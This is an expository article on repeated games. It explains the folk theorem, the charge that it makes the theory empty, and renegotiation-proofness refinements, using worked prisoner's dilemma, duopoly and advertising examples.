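# Too many equilibria in repeated games: the charge of emptiness, renegotiation-proofness and equilibrium selection

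## The folk theorem and the charge that it predicts anything

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision many times, and each can react to what the others did before. Economists use repeated games to study how rival firms keep prices high without a contract and, more generally, how people cooperate in long relationships when no court makes them. The main difficulty with these games comes from their central result, the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew the idea informally before anyone published it. According to the theorem, if the players are patient enough and know of no last round, a very wide range of outcomes can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing course alone. Critics have concluded that the theory predicts anything and so explains little, and since the 1980s game theorists have proposed several ways to narrow the set of equilibria.

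### A prisoner's dilemma, repeated

Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989) uses the following prisoner's dilemma as its first example. Player 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. In a single round, both players therefore defect and get 0, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

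Now suppose the players repeat this one-shot game, called the stage game, in period after period. Each player weighs the future by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth δ now, and a higher δ means a more patient player. The discount factor can also cover the chance that the relationship ends, as Rasmusen (1992) points out in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*. If the game ends after each period with some fixed probability, future payoffs count for less in the same way. There must be no known last period, because both players would defect in it, since nothing follows. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

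Game theorists multiply the discounted sum of a stream of payoffs by (1 − δ) to put it on the same scale as the payoffs in the table. The result is the average payoff, (1 − δ)(g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃ + …), where g₁, g₂ and so on are the payoffs in successive periods. A player who gets 2 in every period has an average payoff of 2, and one who gets 3 in the first period and 0 afterwards has an average payoff of 3(1 − δ).

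A strategy in the repeated game specifies a move for every possible history of play, including histories that would never occur if everyone followed their strategies. A pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, neither player can gain by deviating alone. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. A continuation equilibrium is what an equilibrium prescribes from some history onward.

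The standard example is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until anyone defects and then defects for ever. If player 2 follows this strategy, player 1 gets 2 by cooperating throughout. By defecting she gets 3 now and 0 from then on, an average of 3(1 − δ). She does at least as well by cooperating if 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), that is, if δ is at least 1/3. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect for ever and can do no better than defect too, so the threat is subgame perfect. Farrell and Maskin doubt, however, that players who can talk would go through with a punishment that hurts them both.

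Defecting forever, whatever has happened before, is also an equilibrium at every δ. There are many plans in between. The players can defect for k periods and then start grim trigger, which gives each of them 2δᵏ. Or they can take turns, one cooperating in odd periods and the other in even ones, with permanent defection as the penalty for missing a turn. Turn-taking is also an equilibrium once δ reaches 1/3, and it gives very patient players about 1 each.

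### What the theorem states

A player in the example game can always get at least 0 by defecting, and the other can hold her to 0 by defecting too. So 0 is her minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible, and no equilibrium can give her less. Average payoffs are also limited from above, because they must be a mixture of the payoffs in the table's four cells. The payoff pairs that meet both conditions fill a four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3). The corner (8/3, 0) comes from mixing (2, 2) with (3, −1) until player 2's payoff falls to 0.

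Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the version for subgame-perfect equilibrium with discounting. For any feasible pair of payoffs in a two-player game that gives each player more than the minimax payoff, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every δ above it, some subgame-perfect equilibrium has exactly these average payoffs. In the example game, a player may get anything from just above 0 to just below 8/3, as long as the other's payoff keeps the pair in the region. For instance, a five-period cycle in which both cooperate twice and player 2 alone cooperates three times gives player 1 about 2.6 and player 2 about 0.2, which player 2 accepts because the alternative is 0.

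The proof for the example game is short and relies on the threat of permanent defection if anyone leaves the agreed path. James Friedman had already shown that this kind of threat works whenever the target is better for every player than some equilibrium of the stage game. In games where the minimax payoff lies below every stage-game equilibrium payoff, the players need harsher punishments, which may also hurt the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin have both players minimax each other for a fixed number of periods and then return to the original path. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it. The punishment must be long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating, but short enough that players prefer completing it to getting the minimax payoff for ever.

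With three or more players, it may be impossible for all of them to minimax one another at once. The players who punish a deviator then need a reward afterwards. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore add the condition that the set of payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players, so that rewarding a punisher need not benefit the deviator. They show that the theorem can fail without this condition, using a game in which three players always receive the same payoff. No equilibrium of the repeated game gives them an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are, although their minimax payoff is 0.

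### The charge

Franklin Fisher (1989), in *Games Economists Play*, put the theorem "crudely" as "anything that one might imagine as sensible can turn out to be the answer". Enfascination's blog post *Economic game theory's "folk theorem" is not empirically relevant* quotes this line and goes further, arguing that the theorem has nothing to offer the empirical study of behaviour because a game theorist can reply that it allowed for whatever people turn out to do.

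Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A theory that allows every outcome explains none.
2. By the folk theorem, equilibrium allows nearly every outcome of a repeated game.
3. The conditions of the theorem (patience, no known end, moves that everyone observes) hold in the relationships to which economists apply it.
4. Nothing in the theory picks out one equilibrium from the rest.

Some game theorists accept the last step outright. The standard framework assumes that firms have a common understanding, and Farrell notes in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects* that it deals with how they enforce that understanding, not how they reach it.

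In the step about "nearly every outcome", the word "outcome" could mean a payoff or a path of play. The folk theorem is about average payoffs over an endless game, which nobody ever observes. Very different paths of play can have the same average, and when players are very patient, the first hundred periods hardly affect it. So a large set of payoffs does not imply that an observer could see just any path of play.

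Rasmusen closed this gap by proving that any sequence of moves, over any finite number of periods, can be the opening of a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. His theorem needs either the condition on dimensions or two steady equilibria, one of which every player prefers to the other. A repeated prisoner's dilemma with patient players meets both conditions. In that game, the players follow the sequence and then cooperate for ever if nobody has deviated. If anybody deviates, they defect for ever. In one of Rasmusen's five-period examples, both players defect, then player 1 alone cooperates, then player 2 alone cooperates for two periods, then player 1 alone cooperates again. With the payoffs of the example game, δ = 0.54 is enough to make this an equilibrium path. "Nothing can be excluded," Rasmusen writes, and he concludes that "some models are empty because they have no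 observable implications". He does not give up on repeated games, but he thinks the modeller must show why a favoured equilibrium is better than the many others.

### How well the charge holds up

Rasmusen fixes the stretch of play first and then finds players patient enough for it. If the players' patience is fixed first, some behaviour is ruled out. Suppose player 1 is to cooperate for T periods while player 2 defects, after which both cooperate for ever. Player 1's average payoff is 3δᵀ − 1, and she will go along only if this is not negative. That requires a δ of at least about 0.90 for ten periods and 0.99 for a hundred. At δ = 0.9, even a later average payoff of 8/3, the most she could get in any equilibrium, would not make up for thirteen such periods in a row, so no equilibrium without randomisation contains them.

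When δ is below 1/3, the example game has only one equilibrium outcome: both players defect in every period. To see why, let K be the largest average amount of cooperation that any equilibrium requires of a player, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Cooperating to that extent lowers her payoff by K. If she defects forever instead, she loses at most the other player's cooperation from the next period on, which is worth no more than 3δK to her. Hence K ≤ 3δK, so K must be 0 when δ is below 1/3, and the problem of selecting an equilibrium outcome disappears. Fudenberg and Maskin describe the same kind of jump in another prisoner's dilemma, where many equilibria appear all at once at δ = 1/2.

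The value of δ at which the jump occurs depends on the payoffs. When mutual defection yields 0, grim trigger requires δ to be at least the gain from defecting divided by a lone defector's payoff. This threshold is 1/3 in the example game and 1/8 in Rasmusen's version, where cooperation yields 7 and a lone defector gets 8.

Monitoring matters just as much. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which the players see only a public signal. The signal is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both do. With the payoffs of the example game, a defection gains 1 and makes a bad signal only 0.1 more likely, so the punishment after a bad signal must reduce a player's future payoff by 10 to deter it. Bad signals occur one time in ten even when nobody defects, and they do not show who defected,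 so both players are punished. Each loses 1 per period on average, half of what cooperation is worth, however patient the players are. Randomised strategies recover only a little of the loss.

These results only partly answer the charge that the theory has no content. They show how the set of equilibrium outcomes changes, but they don't pick an outcome from it. In the example game, raising δ from 0.2 to 0.6 makes cooperation possible, but permanent defection remains an equilibrium, and whether people cooperate is a question for experiments. The theory makes a definite prediction only when δ is below the threshold, where defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

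A theory can explain an outcome without predicting it, so it is wrong to say that a theory which allows everything explains nothing. If two firms keep their prices high for years, the theory gives the conditions for this to last: each firm must find out about a price cut soon enough, expect a response that costs more than the cut brings in, and be willing to respond that way if the other cuts its price. An investigator can check whether these conditions hold. Much of the research is about such conditions. Pearce's *Repeated Games* surveys a decade of progress on the structure of self-enforcing agreements and covers substantially impatient players as well as folk theorems.

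The complaint about falsifiability should also be directed at applications of the theorem, since no observation can refute a theorem. An application is the claim that certain people have certain payoffs and a certain δ and play an equilibrium, and that claim can be false. Steady cooperation at δ = 0.2 would refute it for the example game. At δ = 0.99, with twenty periods of data, hardly any behavior would. The charge is therefore sound for very patient players observed briefly, but overstated as a verdict on the theory in general.

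### Whether any refinement could succeed

A refinement is an extra requirement that rules out some equilibria. One early hope was that a little doubt about the other player's rationality would narrow the set of equilibria. In a game with a long but finite number of rounds, a small chance that the opponent is "crazy" in some specified way can make cooperation rational and leave far fewer of them. But Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the outcome depends on the kind of craziness assumed. By varying it, however small its probability, they recovered the whole set of payoffs from the infinitely repeated game.

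Weinstein and Yildiz (2009), in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, pushed this much further and called their result an "unrefinable" folk theorem. In the standard model the payoffs are common knowledge: each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. An analyst might find out what the players believe about the payoffs and about each other's beliefs, but can never check all the levels. Weinstein and Yildiz therefore treat two situations as close if the players' beliefs nearly agree up to some high but finite level. They prove that, for patient players, every payoff pair inside the folk-theorem region is, up to a small error, the unique prediction in some situation arbitrarily close to the standard one. This prediction assumes only that each player chooses a best reply to some belief about others who do the same, which is weaker than assuming equilibrium.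 In the nearby situation, only one plan for each player meets this condition.

The construction works by contagion. When δ is above 1/3, it can start with a player whose odd beliefs about the payoffs make grim trigger her only sensible plan. A second player is almost certain that the payoffs are those in the table and that he faces the first player, but he gives a small probability to her view of the payoffs. Grim trigger is a best reply to grim trigger, and the small probability breaks any tie, so it is his only sensible plan too. A third player, almost certain of facing the second, reasons in the same way. After enough steps, the players agree on the payoffs, and on each other's agreement, to as many levels as we like, but each still has only one sensible plan. If the chain instead starts with a player whose only sensible plan is to defect for ever, the same steps lead to permanent defection.

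Weinstein and Yildiz show that their conclusion still holds, for play up to any chosen date, when the players doubt only the stage-game payoffs and it remains common knowledge that the game is repeated with a known δ. The conclusion therefore does not depend entirely on the bizarre payoffs at the start of the chain.

This is a problem for refinements, because an analyst who knows only finitely many levels of the players' beliefs cannot confirm a prediction that depends on a rule such as "choose an efficient equilibrium", even if the rule is right in the model with exact common knowledge. The same problem does not arise for equilibrium itself, since only equilibria can become the unique prediction while the players' expectations stay close to the original ones. Much also depends on what counts as a small change. Weinstein and Yildiz contrast their work with that of Chassang and Takahashi,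 who in 2011 perturbed the game before the players learn anything, and did so without letting today's moves reveal anything about future payoffs. Under those perturbations, an equilibrium is robust if the prescribed moves are the safer choice in every period, counting continuation payoffs, for a player unsure of what the other will do.

Cavounidis and colleagues put the uncertainty in the discount factor instead. They define a Blackwell equilibrium as a single strategy profile that is an equilibrium at every discount factor δ above some threshold, so players don't have to know δ exactly. If each player sees only a private, noisy signal of the other's move, and the signals are independent given the moves, this requirement is so restrictive that the only Blackwell outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is defection in every period.

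The reason is that a player whose opponent follows a fixed plan learns nothing from her private signal about what the opponent has seen or will do next. She will therefore punish after a bad signal and cooperate after a good one only if she is indifferent between the two. If δ is known, the players can adjust future payoffs to make her exactly indifferent, and Hitoshi Matsushima had proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma under this kind of monitoring. For her to be indifferent across a range of discount factors, punishing and cooperating must give her the same payoff in every period, including the present one. But cooperating always lowers her present payoff (by 1 in the example game), so she defects.

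Cavounidis and colleagues admit that independent signals are a special case. When the players observe each other's moves directly, a folk theorem still holds under the Blackwell requirement, although the minimax payoff must be adjusted in games where punishers would have to randomise. The prisoner's dilemma needs no adjustment. In the example game, grim trigger and turn-taking are equilibria when δ is at least 1/3, permanent defection is an equilibrium at every δ, and the region of possible payoffs is as large as before.

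## Efficiency and weak renegotiation-proofness

Most applications of repeated games choose among equilibria by efficiency. The usual assumption is that players who can talk beforehand will not settle for an equilibrium if another strictly Pareto-dominates it, meaning that it gives every player a higher payoff. Farrell and Maskin point out that this seems to presuppose a negotiation in which the players can credibly agree on any subgame-perfect equilibrium. The efficiency assumption is about the players as a group. Debraj Ray remarks in his lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006) that individual rationality alone, even with common knowledge of the game, gives no reason to prefer a good equilibrium to a bad one.

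In the example game with patient players, the rule excludes permanent defection and turn-taking, because grim trigger is better for both players. What remains is the outer edge of the region of equilibrium payoffs, which runs from just short of (8/3, 0) through (2, 2) to just short of (0, 8/3). Along this edge, one player can gain only if the other loses, so the rule cannot rank (2, 2) against (2.6, 0.2). (Payoff dominance, a criterion in Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, has the same limit.)

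### When the players keep talking

A deeper problem appears if the players can talk again after each round. Ray illustrates it with the following game, played twice.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| B | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, both playing B is an equilibrium, and so is both playing C. Both playing A is not, because either player could switch to B and get 5 instead of 4. But over two rounds, the players can agree to start with A, then play B if both did so and C otherwise. A player who deviates gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second. If a payoff in the second round is worth δ times as much as one in the first, the agreement holds when 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. The agreement gives each player 4 + 3δ, the most that any equilibrium can give them both.

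Suppose that somebody has deviated and the second round is about to begin. If the players carry out the punishment they get 1 each, and if they both play B they get 3 each. Players who choose efficient equilibria when they talk before the game should do the same here, and play B. But if they expect this in the first round, neither expects to be punished for deviating, and the best they can do is play B twice, for 3 + 3δ each. Because they can reach an efficient agreement in the second round, each gets 1 less in the first.

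In a game with a known last round, one can apply the efficiency rule to the last round, then to the one before, and so on back to the first. Ray does this for a lender and a borrower and finds that cooperation breaks down periodically. The borrower repays a loan only if default would cost at least as much, and in the last round the only cost is a fixed penalty, so the lender can safely lend only a small amount. One round earlier, the lender can also threaten to make the borrower invest the last loan in the worse of two projects. This threat survives renegotiation because the lender earns the same from both projects, so it gains nothing by relenting. The safe loan grows with the number of rounds remaining until it exceeds what the worse project can absorb. From that round on, only one outcome is efficient, so one round earlier the lender can threaten only the fixed penalty, and the loan drops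 back to its smallest size.

### Weak renegotiation-proofness

An infinitely repeated game has no last round from which to work backwards, so Farrell and Maskin compare the different parts of a single equilibrium. They call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) if none of its continuation equilibria strictly Pareto-dominates another. The idea is that players who have agreed on an equilibrium regard every part of it as credible, so if they face a continuation that is worse for both of them than another part, they can agree to switch. Ray and B. Douglas Bernheim independently arrived at the same condition, which they called internal consistency, in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (1989).

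The condition limits how far past play can affect future play. If players ignored the past because nobody can change it, they could not make threats or cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Subgame perfection, at the other extreme, allows a deviation to lead to a continuation that both players dislike. In a WRP equilibrium, past play can decide between two continuations only if the players do not both prefer the same one.

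Grim trigger fails this test. Its continuation payoffs are (2, 2) as long as nobody has defected and (0, 0) afterwards, so after a defection both players would rather go back to the start. Permanent defection passes because its only continuation is permanent defection. A WRP equilibrium may still be worse for both players than another WRP equilibrium, an objection the next section takes up. For this reason many game theorists treat the condition as necessary but not sufficient. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) reports little disagreement that it is necessary, and more about what to add to it.

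### A punishment that the victim prefers

Farrell conjectured in 1983 that defection in every period was the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that would survive renegotiation. Eric van Damme disproved this in a paper that first circulated in 1986 as *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, and a review of the version published in 1989 called the conjecture "spectacularly wrong". He showed that sufficiently patient players can support any feasible payoffs above the minimax with punishments that benefit the punisher.

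In the example game, one period of punishment is enough. Both players cooperate until one defects. In the next period, the defector cooperates while the other player defects, and then both return to cooperation. If the defector refuses to cooperate in the punishment period, the punishment starts again.

During the punishment, the defector gets −1 and the other player gets 3, and afterwards both get 2. When the punishment begins, the defector's average payoff is −(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3δ − 1, and the other player's is 3(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3 − δ. At δ = 1/2, these are 0.5 and 2.5. The pair (2, 2) does not dominate (0.5, 2.5), because the victim of the defection would lose by agreeing to forgive it. This holds for every δ below 1, since 3 − δ is then more than 2.

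It remains to check that no player wants to deviate:

- A player who is supposed to cooperate along with the other gets 2 by doing so. By defecting she gets 3 now and the punishment afterwards, an average of 3(1 − δ) + δ(3δ − 1). At δ = 1/2 this is 1.75. In general it is no more than 2 if (3δ − 1)(1 − δ) ≥ 0, which means that δ must be at least 1/3.
- A defector who accepts the punishment gets 3δ − 1. If she defects again she gets 0 in this period and faces the same punishment in the next, which is worth δ(3δ − 1). At δ = 1/2 she compares 0.5 with 0.25. Accepting is at least as good whenever 3δ − 1 is not negative, so δ must again be at least 1/3.
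- The player who punishes gets 3 − δ. If she cooperated instead and the players then went back to mutual cooperation, she would get only 2.

The threshold is the same as for grim trigger. At δ = 1/3, the punishment gives the defector an average payoff of 0, which is her minimax payoff, so no punishment could be harsher. Farrell and Maskin's reply to van Damme, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), confirms that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is renegotiation-proof for exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame perfect.

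The WRP condition also applies to what the players do when nobody deviates. Suppose they plan to defect for five periods and then cooperate. At the start, both would rather skip the five periods, so the plan is not WRP, even if the one-period punishment replaces grim trigger. Any period in which both players are certain to defect gives them 0 each, so both would strictly prefer to skip it unless one of them gets 0 from then on. Rasmusen's five-period example, which opens with mutual defection and ends in lasting cooperation, fails for this reason. WRP therefore excludes some paths of play that subgame perfection allows, but not their payoffs, because the players can reach low payoffs in other ways. For instance, if each cooperates with probability 1/4 in every period, each expects 0.5 per period, and the continuation is always the same.

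### Which payoffs are possible

Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1 gives a test for any two-player game. Let v₁ and v₂ be the target payoffs, both above the minimax. For a pair of actions a in the stage game, let gᵢ(a) be player i's payoff and cᵢ(a) her cheating payoff, the most she could get in that period if the other player kept to a. The actions may be random, and Farrell and Maskin assume that each player can see afterwards what probabilities the other used. The target is WRP for all δ close enough to 1 if there are action pairs a¹ and a² such that

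cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ,

where i is either player and j is the other one. In words, there must be a way to punish each player that holds her below the target even if she responds as well as she can, while the player who punishes her gets at least the target. The test is also close to necessary: whatever δ is, no payoffs are WRP unless such pairs exist with ≤ in place of <.

To see why such pairs are enough, suppose that the players can reach the target by repeating one action pair. If player i deviates, they play aⁱ for t periods and then return to the original pair. If she deviates again during the punishment, it starts over. The punishment must be long enough that she does not gain by deviating. With very patient players, this means that her highest possible payoff in one period plus t periods of gᵢ(aⁱ) must be less than t + 1 periods of vᵢ. In the example game, t = 1 works because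 3 − 1 is less than 2 + 2. Player i accepts the punishment because cheating on it brings at most cᵢ(aⁱ) per period, while accepting it leads back to vᵢ. The other player gets at least vⱼ throughout and has no reason to end the punishment early. No continuation then strictly dominates another, because a punishment is never better than the target for the punished player and never worse for the other.

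Conversely, in any WRP equilibrium, player 2 must get at least v₂ in the continuation that is worst for player 1, since otherwise both players would prefer to go back to the beginning. A similar argument shows that player 2 also gets at least v₂ in the first period of this continuation. Player 1's cheating payoff in that period cannot exceed v₁, because otherwise player 1 would cheat, knowing that nothing worse could follow. The actions in that period therefore pass the test.

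The proof contained a mistake that went uncorrected for almost thirty years. Some payoffs are averages that the players cannot reach by randomising independently in a single period, so they must alternate between different action pairs. Their continuation payoffs then change over time, and no pair of continuation payoffs may dominate another. Farrell and Maskin thought that they could always arrange this by using one of the punishment action pairs as part of normal play. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a game with two actions per player in which their construction fails for the target (2.5, 1), although a different choice of punishments works there. The corrected theorem, which Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon published under the same title in 2019, is slightly more demanding because it requires the punisher to get strictly more than the target payoff in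 at least one of the two punishments. The result for the example game is unchanged, since the punisher gets 3 there and no target gives either player more than 8/3.

### How much the condition excludes

In the example game, the same two punishments work for every target. When player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects, player 1's cheating payoff is 0, which is below any target, and player 2 gets more than she would at any target. So for patient players, every payoff pair that the folk theorem allows is also WRP. This is unusual, because in most games holding a player to her minimax payoff hurts the punisher too.

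Farrell and Maskin show what difference this makes in a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce. Production is free and the price is 2 minus total output, so the firms can earn at most 1 between them. By the folk theorem, patient firms could divide this profit in almost any proportion. To punish firm 1, firm 2 has to produce so much that its own profit falls too. If firm 2 produces x and firm 1 produces nothing, firm 2 earns x(2 − x), while firm 1 could earn up to (2 − x)²/4 by cheating. At x = 4/3 these amounts are 8/9 and 1/9, and a larger x lowers both. If firm 1's share of the collusive profit is 1/9 or less, firm 2's is 8/9 or more, and no x keeps firm 1's profit from cheating below its share while giving firm 2 at least its own share. Fully collusive splits are therefore WRP only if each firm gets more than 1/9.

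The limits are tighter in a Bertrand duopoly, where firms choose prices and the one with the lower price serves the whole market. Suppose firm 2 punishes firm 1 by charging a fixed price. Firm 1 can undercut it slightly and earn almost what firm 2 would have earned, so the punishment cannot hold firm 1's profit below what firm 2 would earn from it. Firm 1's target must then be higher than firm 2's, and the same argument with the firms reversed shows that firm 2's must be higher than firm 1's. Zero profit is therefore the only WRP outcome with fixed prices.

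Firm 2 can do better by choosing its price at random, so that firm 1 does not know which price to undercut. If firm 2 holds firm 1's cheating payoff to π, its own expected profit is at most π(1 − ln π). When π is about 0.318, this maximum is about 0.682, the rest of the collusive profit. Each firm must therefore get more than about 0.318 in a fully collusive split.

The result for fixed prices depends on firms being able to undercut each other by as little as they like. *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007) shows that if prices come in discrete steps, the WRP condition excludes no relevant subgame-perfect outcome. Suppose prices are in hundredths and the firms each earn 0.5, half the collusive profit. Firm 2 can punish firm 1 by charging 0.30, which earns it 0.51 if firm 1 stays out of the market. The best firm 1 can do by cheating is to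 charge 0.29 and earn a little under 0.5, and this small difference is enough to prove the theorem.

Farrell and Maskin also give a game in which only the one-shot equilibrium survives. It is Lloyd Shapley's variant of stone-scissors-paper, in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. In the one-shot equilibrium, each player chooses at random and gets 1/3 on average. If they avoided ties and took turns at winning, they could get about 1/2 each, and the folk theorem allows this. But suppose player 2 is punishing player 1, and player 2's likeliest choice has probability m. Player 1 can win with probability m by choosing whatever beats it, and player 2 cannot win with a higher probability than m. Player 1 can therefore get at least as much while being punished as player 2 gets from punishing, so player 1's target cannot be below player 2's. The same holds with the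 players reversed, so their payoffs must be equal in every continuation. If two continuations gave different pairs of equal payoffs, one would be better for both players, which weak renegotiation-proofness rules out. Every continuation must therefore give the same payoffs. Deviations then cannot affect later payoffs, so the players can only repeat the one-shot equilibrium.

Evans and Maskin (1989) show in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that such games are rare exceptions. A generic two-player game with finitely many actions has a WRP equilibrium with efficient payoffs once δ is close enough to 1. "Generic" means that the result holds for almost all payoff tables, and that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can turn an exception, such as Shapley's game, into a game where the result holds. The proof moves along the efficient edge of the feasible payoffs,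 from the end that is worst for player 1 to the end that is worst for player 2. Player 1 is hard to punish at the first end, and player 2 is hard to punish at the second. A continuity argument shows that both can be punished somewhere in between. However, only the payoffs at the start of such an equilibrium need to be efficient, and its punishments may still be inefficient.

The WRP condition seldom rules out efficiency altogether, but it often limits how the players can divide the gains. Kivinen and Kuzmics find such a limit when an expert repeatedly advises a decision-maker whose interests differ from hers. By the folk theorem, a patient expert could always tell the truth while the decision-maker used her advice entirely for his own benefit, because he would ignore her after any lie. But ignoring her hurts them both, so they would renegotiate. A renegotiation-proof punishment would have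 to give the decision-maker at least his target payoff. If that target is the highest payoff possible, he can get it only if the expert is truthful and he uses her advice entirely in his own interest. The expert gains by lying to such a decision-maker, so the punishment would not deter her. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that in every WRP equilibrium, however patient the players are, the decision-maker's payoff is below this maximum by at least some fixed amount. In the standard model of such advice, his highest WRP payoff falls as the expert's bias grows, whereas his highest subgame-perfect payoff does not depend on the bias.

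## Stronger tests and explicit bargaining

Permanent defection is weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) even though both players would rather cooperate, because WRP compares an equilibrium only with its own continuations. A test that rules out permanent defection must compare different agreements, so it needs a criterion for which alternatives the players could credibly propose.

### Strong renegotiation-proofness

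Farrell and Maskin let the players propose any WRP equilibrium. They call a WRP equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) if no other WRP equilibrium strictly Pareto-dominates any of its continuation equilibria. Permanent defection passes this test when δ is below 1/3, since the players then have nothing better to propose. It fails when δ is 1/3 or higher, because cooperation backed by the one-period punishment is then also WRP and gives each player a payoff of 2.

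For patient players, the SRP payoffs in the example game are exactly the efficient ones above the minimax. The one-period punishment helps to explain why efficient agreements survive. When player 1's punishment begins, the players' average payoffs lie on the line segment from (−1, 3) to (2, 2), which is part of the efficient edge of the feasible payoffs, so no other agreement could make both players better off.

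In the Cournot duopoly, the SRP condition raises each firm's minimum share of the collusive profit from 1/9 to 1/4. To hold firm 1 down to 1/9, firm 2 has to produce so much that their joint profit falls below 1. Both would do better under some efficient split that is itself WRP, so SRP allows only punishments that keep joint profit at 1, which requires a total output of 1. In the harshest of these, firm 2 produces 1 and firm 1 produces nothing. Firm 1 could then earn (2 − 1)²/4 = 1/4 by cheating, so its share must be larger than 1/4. For patient firms, the SRP outcomes are the efficient splits that give each firm between 1/4 and 3/4.

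An SRP punishment can still be wasteful if the punisher does as well during it as in any WRP equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin illustrate this with an advertising game.

| | Firm 2 low | Firm 2 high | Firm 2 dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 low | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1 high | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Firm 1 dirty | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

To punish firm 1, firm 2 advertises "dirty" while firm 1 advertises "high". Their combined payoff is 0, although it could be 3. But firm 2 gets 2, and no WRP equilibrium gives either firm more than 2, so no credible proposal can tempt firm 2 to stop the punishment. All the efficient splits from (1, 2) to (2, 1) are SRP in this game.

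In the Bertrand duopoly, no SRP equilibrium exists when the firms are patient. A firm can punish its rival only by choosing prices at random, which wastes some of the profit, and both firms would then prefer another WRP equilibrium. The equilibrium in which both earn nothing forever also fails, because both would rather collude. A test that rejects every equilibrium gives no prediction of what the firms will do. Each rejection is also less convincing, because the equilibrium that players are supposed to switch to fails the same test.

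Farrell and Maskin call SRP "perhaps too demanding". It compares an equilibrium with the whole WRP set, but only a credible proposal should count against an equilibrium, and they introduced SRP precisely because not every WRP equilibrium is credible. Passing SRP is enough to make an equilibrium safe from renegotiation, but may not be necessary. They also suggest a compromise, which compares an equilibrium with as large a part of the WRP set as possible. At every δ, some equilibrium passes that test.

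### Objections to objections

Bernheim and Ray avoid non-existence by letting players answer one objection with another. They compare internally consistent sets, such as the set of all continuations of a WRP equilibrium. One set directly dominates another if some equilibrium in the first strictly Pareto-dominates some equilibrium in the second. One set dominates another if a chain of direct dominations leads from the first to the second. A set is consistent if it dominates every set that dominates it.

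Suppose that A directly dominates B, B directly dominates C, and C directly dominates A. Each set faces a direct objection, so none is SRP. But all three are consistent, because B also dominates A through C, and likewise for the others. Bernheim and Ray prove that a consistent set always exists. Players can resist a proposed switch on the grounds that the new agreement would be open to objections too. Farrell and Maskin doubt that this argument would always convince them, especially if the proposed set is itself consistent.

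In some prisoner's dilemmas, Bernheim and Ray find that only cyclic behaviour is consistent at intermediate values of δ. Turn-taking can be possible where steady cooperation is not, as the example game shows if a lone defector gets 4 instead of 3. Steady cooperation then requires 2 ≥ 4(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2. If the players take turns, the one about to cooperate alone gets −1, then 4, then −1 and so on, an average of (4δ − 1)/(1 + δ), which she will accept if δ is at least 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/2, the players cannot both cooperate even for a single period, because each would need an average of more than 2 afterwards to resist defecting, and the game cannot give both of them that much. Without randomisation, lasting cooperation must therefore alternate. In the original example game, turn-taking and steady cooperation both become possible at 1/3, so there is no such range.

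Ray also doubts that internal consistency is the right starting point. To adapt his example slightly, suppose that a stage game has two equilibria, with payoffs (1, 2) and (2, 1), and another outcome that gives each player 8 but from which a player could gain a little by deviating. The two equilibria form an internally consistent set. But patient players who expect to play only these equilibria from tomorrow onwards can get 8 each today. They plan to alternate between the two equilibria afterwards, but if anyone deviates, they play the one that is worse for the deviator for ever. The set therefore supports a plan that both players prefer to simple alternation, even though simple alternation belongs to the set and is how the plan continues.

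### Would the players forgive again?

Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, drops internal consistency, so an agreement may contain one continuation that everyone likes less than another. He asks instead whether a new equilibrium, proposed as an escape from a punishment, would last. Players will not switch to it if, after some later history, they would all want to abandon its continuation and start the same equilibrium again from the beginning.

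The example game at δ = 1/2 shows the difference. Suppose that after any defection both players defect for one period and then return to cooperation. A defector gets 3, then 0, then 2 forever, which averages exactly 2, so the punishment is just severe enough to deter defection. When the punishment begins, each player's average payoff is 1. The agreement is not WRP, since both players would rather skip the punishment and get 2. Pearce replies that the cooperation they want to return to depends on the same punishment. If they have a good reason to skip it now, they will have the same reason after the next defection, so the threat of punishment will no longer deter defection.

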